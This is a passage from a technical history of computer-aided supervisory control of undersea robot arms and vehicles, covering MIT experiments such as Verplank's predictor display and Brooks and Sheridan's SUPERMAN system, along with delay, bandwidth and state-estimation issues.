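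The work was also deadly. MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976), a briefing for marine companies, cites a British report that put diving deaths in the North Sea at 10 per 1,000 divers a year. That was 33 times the rate for coal mining in the United Kingdom and 220 times the rate for factory work.

The deepest dives may not have been the most dangerous. Sofyanos and Sheridan quoted the chief diving inspector at the UK Department of Energy, who said that at least half of the North Sea accidents over five years had happened in air diving, a simple method used in shallower water. He thought air diving was considerably more dangerous per hour under pressure than deep diving. Sofyanos and Sheridan concluded that shallow work also needed remote vehicles for safety, but that companies chose between divers and vehicles mainly on cost.

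MIT Sea Grant used cost estimates that Moore, an MIT master's student, had made for the Gulf of Mexico in about 1974–75. They cover only time spent working on the bottom. The figures for divers assume a four-man saturation team on a five-day job.

| Method | Cost per hour on the bottom |
|---|---|
| Divers at 200 feet | $1,655 |
| Divers at 500 feet | $2,200 |
| Divers at 800 feet | $2,745 |
| Crewed submersible | about $1,300 |
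| Remote vehicle | $550–600 |

A remote arm was cheap by the hour but slow. In water-tank tests, arms took about four times as long as divers overall. Tapping a hole took only 1.3 times as long, but joining and separating close-fitting connectors took 30 times as long. MIT Sea Grant expected the overall gap to shrink to two or three times in deep water, where divers work less efficiently. If a remote vehicle costs $600 an hour and takes three times as long, it does an hour of the divers' work for $1,800, which is less than the divers cost at 500 feet but more than they cost at 200. A crewed submersible with an equally slow arm would cost $3,900 for the same work, more than the divers at any depth in the table.

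Precise alignment took especially long because the operator had no sense of touch and the arm could block his view. Ferrell and Sheridan had wanted to hand this kind of work to a computer beside the arm.

A crewed submersible also needs a pressure hull and life support, which a remote vehicle does not. Its crew have a wide view and can judge distances at close range, but television cameras already worked in light too dim for the human eye, and sonar could form images in water too cloudy for either. Moore estimated that a remote vehicle cost less than half as much to run. Sofyanos and Sheridan found a much smaller advantage in 1980. A remote vehicle with two or three arms cost $600,000 to $1 million, compared with about $1 million for a crewed submersible, and needed nearly the same cranes and support staff.

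### Sound instead of radio

Most remote vehicles of the time were connected to a ship by a cable that carried power, commands and television. Bosse and Heckman wanted to remove the cable. A free-swimming vehicle has less drag, cannot get a cable tangled in the structure it is inspecting, and does not need a ship that can handle a cable and hold its position. But seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so the vehicle has to use sound to communicate.

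Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a sound signal takes 4 seconds to reach a vehicle 3,000 metres away and return. The round trip to the moon by radio takes 2.6 seconds, the same delay as for an undersea vehicle about 1,950 metres away. For an operator who corrects continuously, the limit on the gain K is about 0.6 per second with the moon's delay and about 0.4 with a 4-second delay.

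Sending pictures is a bigger problem. Doelling (1981), in *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research*, calculates that ordinary television requires about 47 million bits per second, since it shows 30 pictures a second, each with 512 by 512 dots and 6 bits for the brightness of each dot. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, assumed that a sound link could carry 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, even a coarse picture of 80,000 bits would take 8 seconds to send.

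People can do some remote work with very poor pictures. Doelling reports MIT experiments in which operators used a master-slave arm to put pegs into holes and remove nuts, while watching pictures sent over a link limited to 10,000 or 20,000 bits per second. They could trade off resolution, shades of grey and frame rate within that limit. A picture of 128 by 128 dots in eight shades of grey needs about 49,000 bits, so the slower link takes five seconds to send one. The same link can send more than two pictures a second if they are 64 by 64 dots in black and white. Operators preferred different settings for different tasks. Doelling considered the experiments too limited to be definitive.

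Bosse and Heckman thought that an arm on a free-swimming vehicle could work only if it exchanged less data with the operator. This was their main reason for choosing supervisory control, with one computer at the surface and one on the vehicle. A remote computer had been a way to avoid waiting when the work was on the moon, and under the sea it also let the operator manage with fewer pictures.

### The report and its sponsors

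Sheridan and Verplank's report, dated 15 July 1978, covers work that their group did under a Navy contract between 15 March 1977 and 14 June 1978. According to the abstract, they were most interested in how human control of undersea vehicles changes with the degree of automation, the way sensors and controls fit together, and the demands of underwater search, object recovery and manipulation.

The ten-level table is a small part of the 1978 report, which is a broad engineering review. The report begins with vehicles and tasks, then discusses how to divide the work between people and computers. Later sections cover hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms, the performance of human operators, and mathematical models of supervisory control. The last section sets out the research the field still needed.

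One chart in the report, which Sofyanos and Sheridan reprinted, sorts vehicles by how they communicate with the ship and with any underwater "garage" between ship and vehicle. In the caption, Sheridan and Verplank wrote that the means of communication would be important in deciding how to divide control between the human and the computer. An operator with a slow sound link has to leave more to the machine than one with a good cable, who can steer the arm directly.

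The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego cooperated with the MIT group and was building a free-swimming test vehicle with money from the US Geological Survey. The Survey wanted safer offshore drilling and less pollution, and the Navy was interested in search, recovery and rescue. Doelling described an uncrewed vehicle with an arm and no cable as the long-term goal of both groups, though he was not sure they would reach it. He thought the goal was useful because it included the easier problems of controlling an arm from a crewed submersible or over a cable.

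### The case for modest computer aid

The MIT group gave its reasons for undersea supervisory control in a companion conference paper. It listed nine assertions, lettered a to i, which together form an argument by elimination.

The 1978 report starts from the variety of undersea tasks (a). Some are the same every time, and a fixed automatic machine can do them. Many differ each time, so a machine that only repeats a stored routine will fail at them. Divers can adapt, but they were reaching the limits of their depth and skill, and could go beyond them only at great risk and expense (b). Teleoperators offered a way to use a person's adaptability underwater without sending the person down (c). However, existing teleoperators sensed poorly in turbid water, had slow and clumsy hands, and suffered from delay, noise and arms that did not line up with the operator's body (d).

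Computers were becoming smaller and cheaper, which made them a possible remedy (e). The group considered fully autonomous robots, which would be attractive for one-of-a-kind tasks, but nobody had one or understood how to build one (f). Failures under the sea were also so expensive that designers had to be conservative, as in aerospace (g). The group therefore proposed adding "modest computer aiding" and some artificial intelligence to teleoperators, while keeping human senses, movement, memory and judgement, at least for the higher levels of planning and control (h).

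The last assertion (i) is a prediction. As computers improved, they might take over some human functions, but this would place greater demands on others, so the need for better interaction between people and computers would grow.

The case against full autonomy depends on what engineers could build in 1978, so it could weaken as machines improved. The prediction was meant to hold even with better machines, but the other eight assertions do not establish it, and the group offered no measurements to support it. McCandlish's view that supervisory control takes more training than direct control partly fits the prediction.

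The call for conservative design could also count against the proposal, because a computer is one more thing that can break. MIT Sea Grant had warned in 1976 that companies working offshore valued simplicity and reliability, while the designers of remote arms enjoyed complexity and tolerated failures they could repair. Industry had mostly avoided computer-controlled arms for that reason. The nine assertions include no evidence that a teleoperator with a computer would fail less often than one without.

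### Relieve, extend, back up or replace

The conference paper also classifies the roles of the human and the computer. The human plans, gives orders, monitors and intervenes. The computer can help the operator in four ways, two under shared control and two under traded control.

- **Relieve** (shared): the computer makes the operator's part easier, for example by holding the vehicle at a constant height while he steers.
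- **Extend** (shared): the computer lets the operator do more than he could alone, for example by moving the arm to cancel the vehicle's drift.
- **Back up** (traded): the computer takes over if the operator fails, for example by bringing the vehicle to the surface if his commands stop arriving.
- **Replace** (traded): the computer does the whole task, such as running a search pattern along parallel tracks.

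The same device can play more than one of these roles. A system that holds the vehicle's height relieves an operator who could do this himself with some effort. It extends the operator's abilities when he controls the vehicle over a slow acoustic link, because he could not hold the height himself.

MIT later tested the arm that cancels drift by having operators work on a moving table with and without the compensation. Doelling reports that the compensation substantially shortened most of the tasks, including tracing a rectangle and moving pegs between holes, but made no noticeable difference to turning a valve. How much such an aid helps the operator may therefore depend on the task.

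The MIT group had no quantitative theory of the four roles, so they could not calculate which role would suit a given task. They used the scheme to think through what kinds of computer aid to build into an experimental system.

### Verplank's predictor display

A computer can also help an operator who stays in direct control. Verplank studied this with money from the same Navy contract, after discussions with MIT Sea Grant and the Harbor Branch Foundation about controlling vehicles without cables.

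He assumed a vehicle about 5,000 feet away, so a signal took 1 second each way, and a picture that took 8 seconds to send. Each picture is 9 seconds old when the operator first sees it. If the operator responds at once, the command takes another second to arrive, so it is based on a view that is 10 seconds old by the time the vehicle receives it. The picture stays on the screen for 8 seconds until the next one replaces it, so a command sent just before the change is based on a view that is 18 seconds old when it arrives.

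Verplank's remedy was to draw a symbol of the vehicle on top of the old picture. A computer at the surface has a model of how the vehicle responds to commands. The computer predicts where the vehicle will be after carrying out the latest commands and immediately moves the symbol there. The operator steers the symbol, and the real vehicle follows. Submarine designers had used such predictor displays first. NASA had considered them for uncrewed vehicles on the moon but, as Verplank noted, sent astronauts instead.

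He tested the display in a simulation. The screen showed a random landscape in perspective, with two straight ridges for the operator to follow, and the view changed every 8 seconds. The operator used a joystick to set the forward speed and rate of turn. The simulated vehicle kept a constant height automatically, and there were no currents. A second, stationary symbol marked where the next picture would come from. Dotted lines on this symbol showed the camera's field of view and reduced the operators' considerable confusion about how the picture would change next.

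Without the predictor, an operator could keep track of a ridge only by going extremely slowly, and following one of the two ridges took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With the predictor, he could move almost continuously and followed both ridges in three minutes with 23 pictures, less than a third of the time per ridge.

Verplank also let the operator ask for a picture instead of receiving one every 8 seconds. When pictures come automatically and the operator starts a short movement as one arrives, the next picture cannot show the movement because the vehicle took it a second before he started. The first picture that shows the movement arrives 16 seconds after he started. If he instead finishes the movement and then asks for a picture, he gets it in 10 seconds and knows that it shows the finished movement. Operators who worked this way moved faster between pictures and then waited, much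 as Ferrell's subjects had. They took about as long to complete the course as before but needed only a third to a half as many pictures.

Verplank called his results "at best preliminary". He showed typical paths instead of averages over a group of operators, and tried only one combination of delays. The test was also easy for the predictor, because nothing disturbed the vehicle and the model could predict its motion almost perfectly. In the sea, an unmodelled current of half a metre per second would carry the vehicle 5 to 9 metres from its symbol during the 10 to 18 seconds the prediction has to cover. Verplank suggested correcting the model with position readings from acoustic beacons, which arrive sooner than pictures, and estimating the current from the remaining errors.

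The symbol predicts how the vehicle will respond to commands, so it can help an operator cross open ground. It cannot show whether the jaws have slipped off a valve handle, because the model does not include contact between them. Verplank thought the most productive approach would probably combine display aids with simple automatic control, such as holding the vehicle's depth and heading, rather than rely on the display alone.

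## Did supervisory manipulation beat manual control in tests?

In 1978 the MIT group argued for modest computer aid without measurements to support it. A year later, Thurston Brooks, one of Sheridan's master's students, provided some measurements. He built a system called SUPERMAN and compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control on the same arm. Supervisory control was faster than using switches or a joystick, but it rarely beat master-slave control with force feedback.

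### Operating SUPERMAN

The arm was an Argonne E-2, the model Black had used in his delay experiments. An Interdata 70 computer with 64 kilobytes of memory controlled it. The laboratory nicknamed the computer Murphy.

The operator normally worked in the standby state, in which he moved the arm himself using one of six manual modes. In two of them, the slave arm copied the master's position, with or without force feedback. In another two, he set the arm's speed with either a joystick or a separate on/off switch for each motion. The last two combined position and speed control. In one, the slave copied the master within a boundary, and beyond it the master worked like a joystick.

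To write a program, the operator went to the define state and entered a list of commands, which he could correct in the edit state. In the execute state, the computer suspended manual control and ran the program. The operator could halt the program with a stop button and then let it continue, jump to another part of it or return to standby. He could also pull on the master, the joystick or a switch, which put the computer into the takeover state.

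The operator used sixteen buttons, most with two functions, to give commands such as "grasp" and "open", and a dial to set quantities such as grip force. He used a keyboard to name programs, write messages and edit. To enter a position, he moved the arm there and pressed a button. One button recorded a place where the arm should stop, and another a place it should pass through without stopping. A third recorded the whole movement by sampling the arm's position ten times a second.

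Brooks and Sheridan chose this small, fixed vocabulary over ordinary sentences because it took fewer keystrokes. They pointed out that a surgeon says "scalpel" to the nurse, not "I want you to get me the scalpel now".

### Taking a nut off a bolt

One of their example programs removes a nut. In plain words, its steps are:

1. Treat all the positions that follow as relative.
2. Move the hand onto the nut.
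3. Grasp the nut with a set force.
4. Turn the hand 180 degrees.
5. Pull back a short way, in the direction that would take the nut off.
6. If the force against the pull is above a set limit, go to step 7. If it is below the limit, go to step 8.
7. The nut is still on the bolt. Move the hand forward again, let go, and return to step 2.
8. The nut is free. End the program.

The operator demonstrates only two hand positions, one on the nut and one after the half-turn, and enters everything else with the buttons and the dial.

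Hill and Bliss's program had also pulled on the nut after each half-turn, taking low resistance as a sign that the nut was free. This spared the operator from counting threads or watching for the nut to come loose. But the pull would also meet little resistance if the jaws slipped off, and the program as written would then treat the nut as free.

A program for the opposite job, screwing in a bolt, used force tests to detect failures. If the turning force became too high during the first turn, the bolt was cross-threaded. After that turn the arm pulled back on the bolt, and if it met too little resistance, the threads had not engaged. Otherwise the arm kept turning until the bolt was tight enough. McCandlish's search program had no such test for failure.

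A second, shorter program puts the nut in a box. The arm passes over the edge of the box, stops above the middle, opens its jaws and leaves the way it came. The operator can join the two programs and store them under one button. He then lines the hand up with a nut and presses the button. The computer removes the nut, drops it in the box and returns the arm to where it was when he pressed the button. The master arm has not moved, so the two arms match again when the operator resumes control.

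### Absolute and relative tasks

The box program needs no adjustment if the box is fixed to the vehicle, because the arm's joints turn through the same angles every time. Brooks and Sheridan called this an absolute task. Using a car's pedals and light switches is a nearly absolute task for the driver, because they stay in the same place relative to the seat wherever the car goes.

Removing a nut is a relative task, like turning a valve, so the joint angles depend on where the nut is. The operator places the manipulator's hand on the nut, and the computer calculates the other positions from there without needing computer vision.

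Suppose the operator teaches the arm to turn a nut with a wrench 20 centimetres long. The hand starts due west of the nut and makes a quarter-turn anticlockwise, seen from above, so it ends due south of the nut, having moved 20 centimetres east and 20 south. Later the arm approaches another nut from the north. The same quarter-turn now moves the hand 20 centimetres south and 20 west. The compass directions differ, but relative to the hand's starting position, facing the nut, both movements go 20 centimetres forward and 20 to the right.

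For an arm that moves in three dimensions, the computer uses matrices, tables of numbers that each hold a position and an orientation of the hand relative to the arm's base. The calculation amounts to:

P′ = E · S⁻¹ · P

S is the hand's starting position when the operator taught the program, and P is a later position he taught. S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, so S⁻¹ · P describes the later position relative to the start. E is the hand's position when the operator runs the program. Multiplying by E gives P′, the position the hand must now reach. The computer then calculates the joint angles. If any position is out of reach, the computer cancels the program before the arm moves and displays a message.

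Brooks and Sheridan also separated fixed tasks from moving ones. Putting a coin in a drinks machine is a fixed task, while putting one in a turnstile as you walk through is a moving task. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. All the tasks in their experiments were fixed, although work at sea might involve many moving ones.

### Interrupting the program

If the operator of a master-slave arm interrupts a program halfway, the master and slave arms are out of alignment when he takes over. A joystick avoids this problem because it controls the arm's speed, so the arm can start from any position. Pilots take over from an autopilot in much the same way.

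Brooks and Sheridan considered having the master follow the slave throughout the program, but some of the motions would have been too complicated for the operator's hand to follow. Instead, they preserved the offset between the arms when the operator took over, then reduced it gradually while he worked. He could speed this up by pressing the stop button, but he could not leave the takeover state until the offset was gone.

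While the offset lasts, the slave is harder to control because its joints stand at different angles from the master's, so moving the master left might send the slave upwards. Brooks and Sheridan cited work by Vertut, who found that operators could compensate when the master was rotated 30 degrees relative to the slave but did much worse beyond 45 degrees. Removing the offset too quickly also disturbs the operator, because the slave then makes movements he did not command. Brooks and Sheridan chose the removal speed by asking two people which setting felt best.

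The same two subjects then took part in a simulated emergency. The slave arm, holding a pen, wandered over a sheet of paper. When it entered a marked circle, the subject had to take over and steer it round an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as possible. Each did this three times with the joystick and three times with the master. On average, both took two seconds longer with the joystick, and they generally ended farther from the target. One subject's average distance from the correct path reached 7.2 inches just after taking over with the joystick. In this small test, the mismatched master was the better control for emergencies. Brooks and Sheridan still wanted to let operators choose, because a very large offset might make the joystick easier.

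The operator also had to know when control had passed between him and the computer. The computer gave the master a small jerk to signal the trade, and sounded a tone before moving the master to a new position. Brooks and Sheridan thought operators should notice traded control at once, but shared control should be unobtrusive.

### Six undersea tasks in a laboratory

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe tests of six tasks that they considered typical of undersea work:

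- fetching a tool from a rack and seating it properly in the hand;
- returning the tool to the rack, which meant fitting it onto two pins an eighth of an inch wide;
- removing a nut without dropping it;
- picking up 13 scattered blocks and putting each in one of two buckets according to its size;
- opening or closing a valve;
- filling a bucket with a shovel from a box of plastic beads that stood in for the seabed.

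The subjects used four manual modes, which Brooks and Sheridan ranked from simplest to most complex as master-slave with force feedback, master-slave without it, joystick, and switches. Subjects watched either one television view or two and did each version five times. There was no time delay, and the pictures were clear and continuous.

Under supervisory control, how much the subject did himself depended on the task. Fetching or returning a tool took one button press, because the rack was fixed to the base of the arm. For the nut and the valve, the subject lined up the manipulator's hand and then pressed a button. For the blocks, he grasped each one himself, then pressed one of two buttons to send it to a bucket. When digging, he positioned the shovel, and the computer scooped and emptied it.

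The total time was therefore the subject's time to set up the task plus the computer's time to carry it out. Because the computer's time was nearly constant, Brooks and Sheridan were able to cut the number of runs from 1,120 to 680. Instead of running the supervised versions of the nut and valve tasks, they timed how long the subject took to reach the nut or valve under manual control and added the computer's constant time for the rest. This assumes that people line up the manipulator's hand as quickly for a program as they do for manual work, which may not hold if the program needs a more exact starting position.

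### Which manual modes did the computer beat?

| Task | Kind | Manual modes slower than supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Absolute | All except master-slave with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Absolute | All except master-slave with force feedback |
| Removing a nut | Relative | All except master-slave with force feedback |
| Turning a valve | Relative | All four with one view, only the more complex ones with two |
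| Sorting blocks | Both | Joystick and switches |
| Digging | Both | Joystick and switches |

Supervisory control was faster than both forms of rate control in every task. It saved the most time in fetching and returning tools, where the subject had nothing to set up. It was faster than a master-slave arm without force feedback mainly when the work required a sense of touch, as in fitting a tool onto its pins. Picking up a block requires little sense of touch, so subjects didn't need force feedback and were faster controlling the arm manually than using the computer.

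Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control except master-slave with force feedback. The results for sorting and digging do not support such a broad claim, because a master-slave arm without force feedback was also faster than supervisory control in those tasks. In the valve task with one view, however, supervisory control beat even the arm with force feedback.

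In principle, a computer could copy an operator's best movements and be at least as fast. Brooks and Sheridan blamed the shortfall partly on the time the computer spent calculating paths and checking sensors. They also noticed that people adapted and blended their movements as they worked, while the computer moved through a more rigid series of positions. A faster processor would speed up the calculations, but more flexible movement would also require better programs.

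The second television view helped with precise work, such as returning the tool, removing the nut and turning the valve, but made little difference to sorting and digging.

### Errors and fatigue

Subjects collided with things, seated tools badly, dropped nuts and missed buckets. They generally made more errors as the manual mode became more complex, but in some tasks they made fewer with switches than with the joystick. Brooks and Sheridan attributed this partly to subjects taking more care with switches, because even a simple movement required thought. The switches also helped because one of them happened to turn the hand around the same axis as the nut or valve.

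Brooks and Sheridan report fewer errors under supervisory control in all cases. But for the nut and the valve, supervisory control could not have come out worse, because they counted only the collisions that subjects had while reaching the nut or valve by hand, and no errors for the computer's part of the work. The sorting and digging tasks are better evidence, because subjects actually did those with the computer. The supervised digging runs had no errors, but there was only one such run for each combination of manual mode and view. In the tool-fetching task, the difference between supervisory control and master-slave control with force feedback was so small that Brooks and Sheridan doubted it was statistically significant.

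The computer also made a new kind of error possible. While sorting blocks in quick succession, subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button, so the arm delivered the block to the wrong bucket.

Subjects complained of fatigue and boredom with the manual runs and needed rests between them. They did the supervised runs one after another without such complaints. Brooks and Sheridan noticed the difference only afterwards and had not measured fatigue, but they thought it could matter a good deal in long jobs.

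### How far do the results reach?

There were only seven subjects. Four had about 20 hours of training each, and two had three hours each. The seventh was Brooks, who had designed the system and had over 200 hours of practice. No more than three people did any one task. Brooks did all six, and he was the only subject for the valve and digging tasks. His runs also make up half of the averages for the tool and nut tasks, because those averages left out the untrained subject. As the designer, he was probably unusually good at using the system, but he was also unusually good at manual control, so it is hard to tell which way this biased the comparison.

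The untrained subjects gained more from supervisory control than the trained ones did. This seems to conflict with McCandlish's view that supervisors need more training, but his programs left more to the operator's judgement than SUPERMAN's tool programs did. How much training a supervisor needs probably depends on how much of the task the program leaves to him.

The times also leave out the work of writing the programs. If a program takes ten minutes to write and test and saves 20 seconds per use, the operator has to use it 30 times to make up that time. In the 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank hypothesized that supervisory control would be slower than direct control for simple tasks, because of the time spent on programming, and faster above some level of complexity. Brooks and Sheridan looked for this crossover in their data but had no independent measure of complexity. When they ranked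 the tasks by how long each took under manual control, the order of the nut and the valve depended on whether the operator used the joystick or the switches. They concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis.

The tasks were all familiar. Brooks and Sheridan moved the nut and valve between runs, so the programs had to handle new positions, but not a rusted nut or an unfamiliar valve. The experiments did little to test the operator's adaptability, which was a main reason for keeping him in the loop.

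Brooks and Sheridan had also intended to test time delays and slow pictures, but the equipment was not ready. They argued that such conditions could only make supervisory control look better, so their tests were a worst case for it. Earlier work supports their argument about delays, since Hill and Bliss's nut program had shown its largest advantage with a delay. But a delay would also make operators slower to notice a failed program and take over, and Brooks and Sheridan's tests did not measure this effect.

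### Working on a moving target

A program that starts from the position of a nut goes wrong if the nut then moves relative to the arm, for example because a current pushes the vehicle. Brooks and Sheridan worked out the mathematics for this case but had not tested it. They proposed attaching a second arm to the workpiece, with a magnet or a built-in socket, to measure how the workpiece moved relative to the vehicle.

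The calculation resembles the one for relative tasks, except that the computer has to keep repeating it:

H(t) = T(t) · C

T(t) is the measured position of the target at time t, and C is where the operator wants the hand relative to the target. H(t) is where the hand has to be. If the operator holds still, C stays constant, and the hand moves with the target. If the vehicle drifts five centimetres to the left, the computer moves the hand five centimetres to the right. The operator can work as if the target were fixed, so this is shared control, whereas SUPERMAN's programs traded control.

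Tani (1980), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, set out to evaluate such compensation at MIT, using a master-slave arm and a table that moved the object. This appears to be the experiment that Doelling later summarized, in which compensation helped except when the task was turning a valve. This may be because a hand gripping a valve moves with it anyway, so the computer has less to correct.

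A year later, Hirabayashi, another of Sheridan's students, extended the idea to assembly in *Supervisory Manipulation for Assembling Mechanical Parts While Compensating for Relative Motion* (1981). Hirabayashi aimed to have the arm compensate automatically for random motion of the object, which is harder to handle than steady drift because the computer cannot predict it and has to measure it quickly enough.

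## How do the operator's computer and the remote computer divide the work?

Brooks's arm was in a laboratory, where one computer could handle both the buttons and the motors. A vehicle on the moon or the seabed needs a computer at each end of the link. The human-interactive computer, beside the operator, interprets his instructions and presents information to him. The task-interactive computer, beside the machine, reads the sensors, drives the motors and carries out the instructions.

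This two-computer arrangement developed in stages. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976), a chapter in a NATO conference volume, diagrams five elements and lists the functions of each. It describes a person who divides attention among several displays and intermittently sends new programs to a computer, which continuously controls a physical process. By 1979 Brooks and Sheridan were describing a computer at each end of the link. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) drew a single computer between the operator and the process, then split it into the operator's computer and the remote computer. He wrote that the two are typically separated by either a delay or a limit on how much data can pass.

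The full chain runs as follows:

1. The human operator chooses goals and gives instructions.
2. The human-interactive computer turns the instructions into messages for the machine, and turns reports from the machine into displays.
3. The communication link carries both.
4. The task-interactive computer turns each message into movements and corrects them with sensor readings.
5. The machine moves.
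6. The task, such as a valve or a nut, responds, and the sensors measure the result.

Sheridan divided the human-interactive computer's work into two parts. One passes on commands and coordinates the machines, like an organization's command staff. The other answers the operator's questions and gives advice, like a research staff. The operator does not normally deal with the task-interactive computer directly, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence.

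Neither computer has to be complex. The simplest example in Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) is a lift, where a few relays serve as the computer. The doors close automatically, and the lift operator presses a button to reverse them if he sees a passenger coming.

### From the operator to the valve and back

An operator on a ship might need to close a valve on a wellhead 3,000 metres away, using a sound link that carries 10,000 bits per second. The operator steers the arm's jaws to the handle, sets a limit on the turning force and presses a button marked "close valve". The human-interactive computer looks up the matching program, adds the limit and checks that the arm can reach every position. It then sends a message of perhaps 500 bits, which takes 0.05 seconds to transmit and 2 seconds to arrive.

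The task-interactive computer closes the jaws to the set grip force and starts to turn the handle. It reads the sensors and adjusts the motors a hundred times a second. After each turn, it sends the ship only a short report, which the human-interactive computer uses to update a count on the screen.

On the third turn the handle snaps, and the resistance drops almost to zero well before the valve should have closed. If the programmer included a test for too little resistance, as Brooks and Sheridan did for screwing in a bolt, the task-interactive computer can stop the arm within a few hundredths of a second. It sends the operator's computer a fault code, the angle of the handle and the width of the jaws.

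Two seconds later the human-interactive computer receives these numbers. It displays a message that resistance was lost on the third turn with the jaws still closed, and lists two possible causes, a broken handle and a slipped grip. If the task-interactive computer also sends a coarse picture of 80,000 bits, the operator has it about 10 seconds after the break. He sees the broken handle and decides whether to grip the remaining stem or fetch another tool, and that decision becomes the next instruction.

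Inagaki's short Japanese introduction, *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?", 2018), describes the same translation in both directions. The human-interactive computer interprets the person's instructions, and it also analyses signals about the machine's state and presents them in an easily understood form. Sheridan's paper on space telerobotics lists what the two sides exchange. The person sends goals, constraints, plans and contingencies as well as orders, and receives reports of accomplishments and difficulties, along with raw sensor data on request.

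### Why the fast loop stays at the machine

The chain contains three feedback loops, one inside another.

| Loop | Runs through | Corrects | Usual time for one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Sensors, task-interactive computer, motors | Force and position | Milliseconds |
| Middle | Both computers and the link | Displays and the operator's model of the machine | One link delay or longer |
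| Outer | The whole chain, including the person | Goals and programs | Seconds to hours |

Each loop sets the target for the one inside it. The operator decides that the valve should be closed, and the inner loop holds the force his instruction specifies.

The inner loop must not cross the link because the delay would severely limit its gain. A loop that corrects continuously is stable only if its gain times its delay is less than about 1.57. With a delay of 10 milliseconds between a sensor reading and the motors' response, the gain can be as high as about 157 per second, compared with 0.6 per second for the lunar delay.

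To avoid any overshoot, both gains must be about four times lower, at 37 and 0.14 per second. At those settings, each loop takes a little over six times its delay to reduce an error to a hundredth of its starting size. If the jaws are 1 centimetre off, the local loop brings them within a tenth of a millimetre in about 0.06 seconds, and the loop through the moon link takes about 16 seconds. A real arm under local control would take longer than 0.06 seconds, because its weight and the strength of its motors would limit its speed instead of the link.

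A faster processor on the operator's side would not help, because the delay depends on where the control loop closes. If the sensor readings had to travel to the ship for comparison with the force limit, the result would reach the valve 4 seconds after the reading, even if the comparison took only a microsecond.

The tolerable delay depends on how fast the machine responds. O'Brien's MIT thesis, *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics* (1996), compares the delay with the machine's time constant, roughly its response time to a command. A 2-second delay hardly matters if the time constant is half a minute, but is overwhelming if it is half a second. The stability limit leads to the same conclusion. Correcting errors about as fast as the machine responds requires a gain of about one divided by the time constant. Gain times delay is then 0.07 for the slow machine, far below the limit,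 and 4 for the fast one, far above it. A control loop across a slow link could therefore work for a slow chemical process but be useless for a robot arm.

O'Brien wanted to control robots despite delays of more than 40 times their time constants, about 25 times the longest delay that allows continuous correction at the robot's own speed. He gave the robot a set of basic tasks that it could complete by itself, such as touching a surface, following it or measuring its stiffness. The operator could combine these into larger jobs, for example finding the stiffest spot on an object.

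The basic tasks must not be too short. If each one takes a second and the operator waits 2.6 seconds before sending the next, the robot works only 28 per cent of the time. With 30-second tasks, it works 92 per cent of the time. But a longer task leaves more time for something to go wrong before the operator can react. O'Brien credits Sheridan with three conditions under which the delay is acceptable: each task achieves a large enough part of the goal, disturbances are slow, and the remote system is trustworthy.

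Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control requires the remote computer to close a loop through its own sensors. Their broader definition also includes a computer that only expands a command into detailed movements, or condenses readings into a summary, without responding to new information from the task. If a valve sticks, a computer that only expands commands will keep pushing as planned. The operator may not know which kind of computer he has, because he sees and acts through it either way.

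### A model to try plans on

Since the operator cannot see the machine's current state, the human-interactive computer can keep a model of it. The model may be a set of equations for how the vehicle moves, or a list of rules such as "if the resistance drops early, the grip may have slipped". Sheridan and Hennessy describe testing a plan by running the model faster than real time, from a starting point the operator chooses, to predict what a certain command would do.

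Sheridan described how this could work during a space mission. The operator tries commands on the model and revises them until he is satisfied with the result, then sends them to the real machine. Reports from the machine keep the model up to date, so each trial starts from the current situation. At the wellhead, a trial might show the arm's elbow hitting a pipe halfway through the turn, and the operator could choose another approach before the real arm moved.

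A predictor display like Verplank's uses a model differently. The operator's commands go straight to the vehicle as well as to the model, so he cannot take back a bad one. Sheridan considered this kind of prediction useful for direct control but unnecessary for supervisory control, in which the remote computer handles the movements that the delay would disrupt.

### Working out where the machine is

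The other main use of the model is state estimation, which means working out the most likely condition of the machine from readings that are late, noisy or in conflict. Control engineers call a program that does this an observer or, in one common form, a Kalman filter. Sheridan's 1976 chapter already cited Kalman's original paper of 1960. The program first predicts the state from the model, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

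new estimate = prediction + L · (measurement − prediction)

L is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on which of the two is more reliable. In the simplest case,

L = p² / (p² + m²)

where p is the typical error of the prediction and m is the typical error of the measurement. If the model puts the vehicle 12 metres from the wellhead, give or take 2 metres, and an acoustic beacon puts it at 9 metres, give or take 1, then L is 4/5. The new estimate is 12 − 0.8 × 3 = 9.6 metres, with a typical error of about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than that of either source.

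The beacon's reading is also 2 seconds old by the time it reaches the ship, so the program has to compare the reading with the model's prediction for the moment of measurement, then run the model forward 2 seconds. If the vehicle is moving towards the wellhead at half a metre per second, it is now about 8.6 metres away.

The display also has to suit the operator. Sheridan reported research in which operators could not take in state information that was too complex, so they simplified it by estimating averages and ignoring the spread. An operator who reads "8.6 metres" and ignores the margin of error may drive the vehicle into the wellhead.

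The same model helps to detect failures. A program can compare actual readings with those the model predicts for normal operation and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Sheridan argued that operators need this help because a broken part may cause no abnormal reading until somebody uses it, and an abnormal reading may come from a fault elsewhere. He still wanted the operator to be the final judge.

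### Specific models and correct models

A model can be very specific and still be wrong. Sheridan kept these two properties apart in his 1984 report. He measured specificity, which he called knowledge, by how far a model narrows down the possible states:

knowledge = log₂ n − Σ pᵢ · log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here n is the number of possible states, pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to state i, and the result is in bits. States with zero probability add nothing to the sum.

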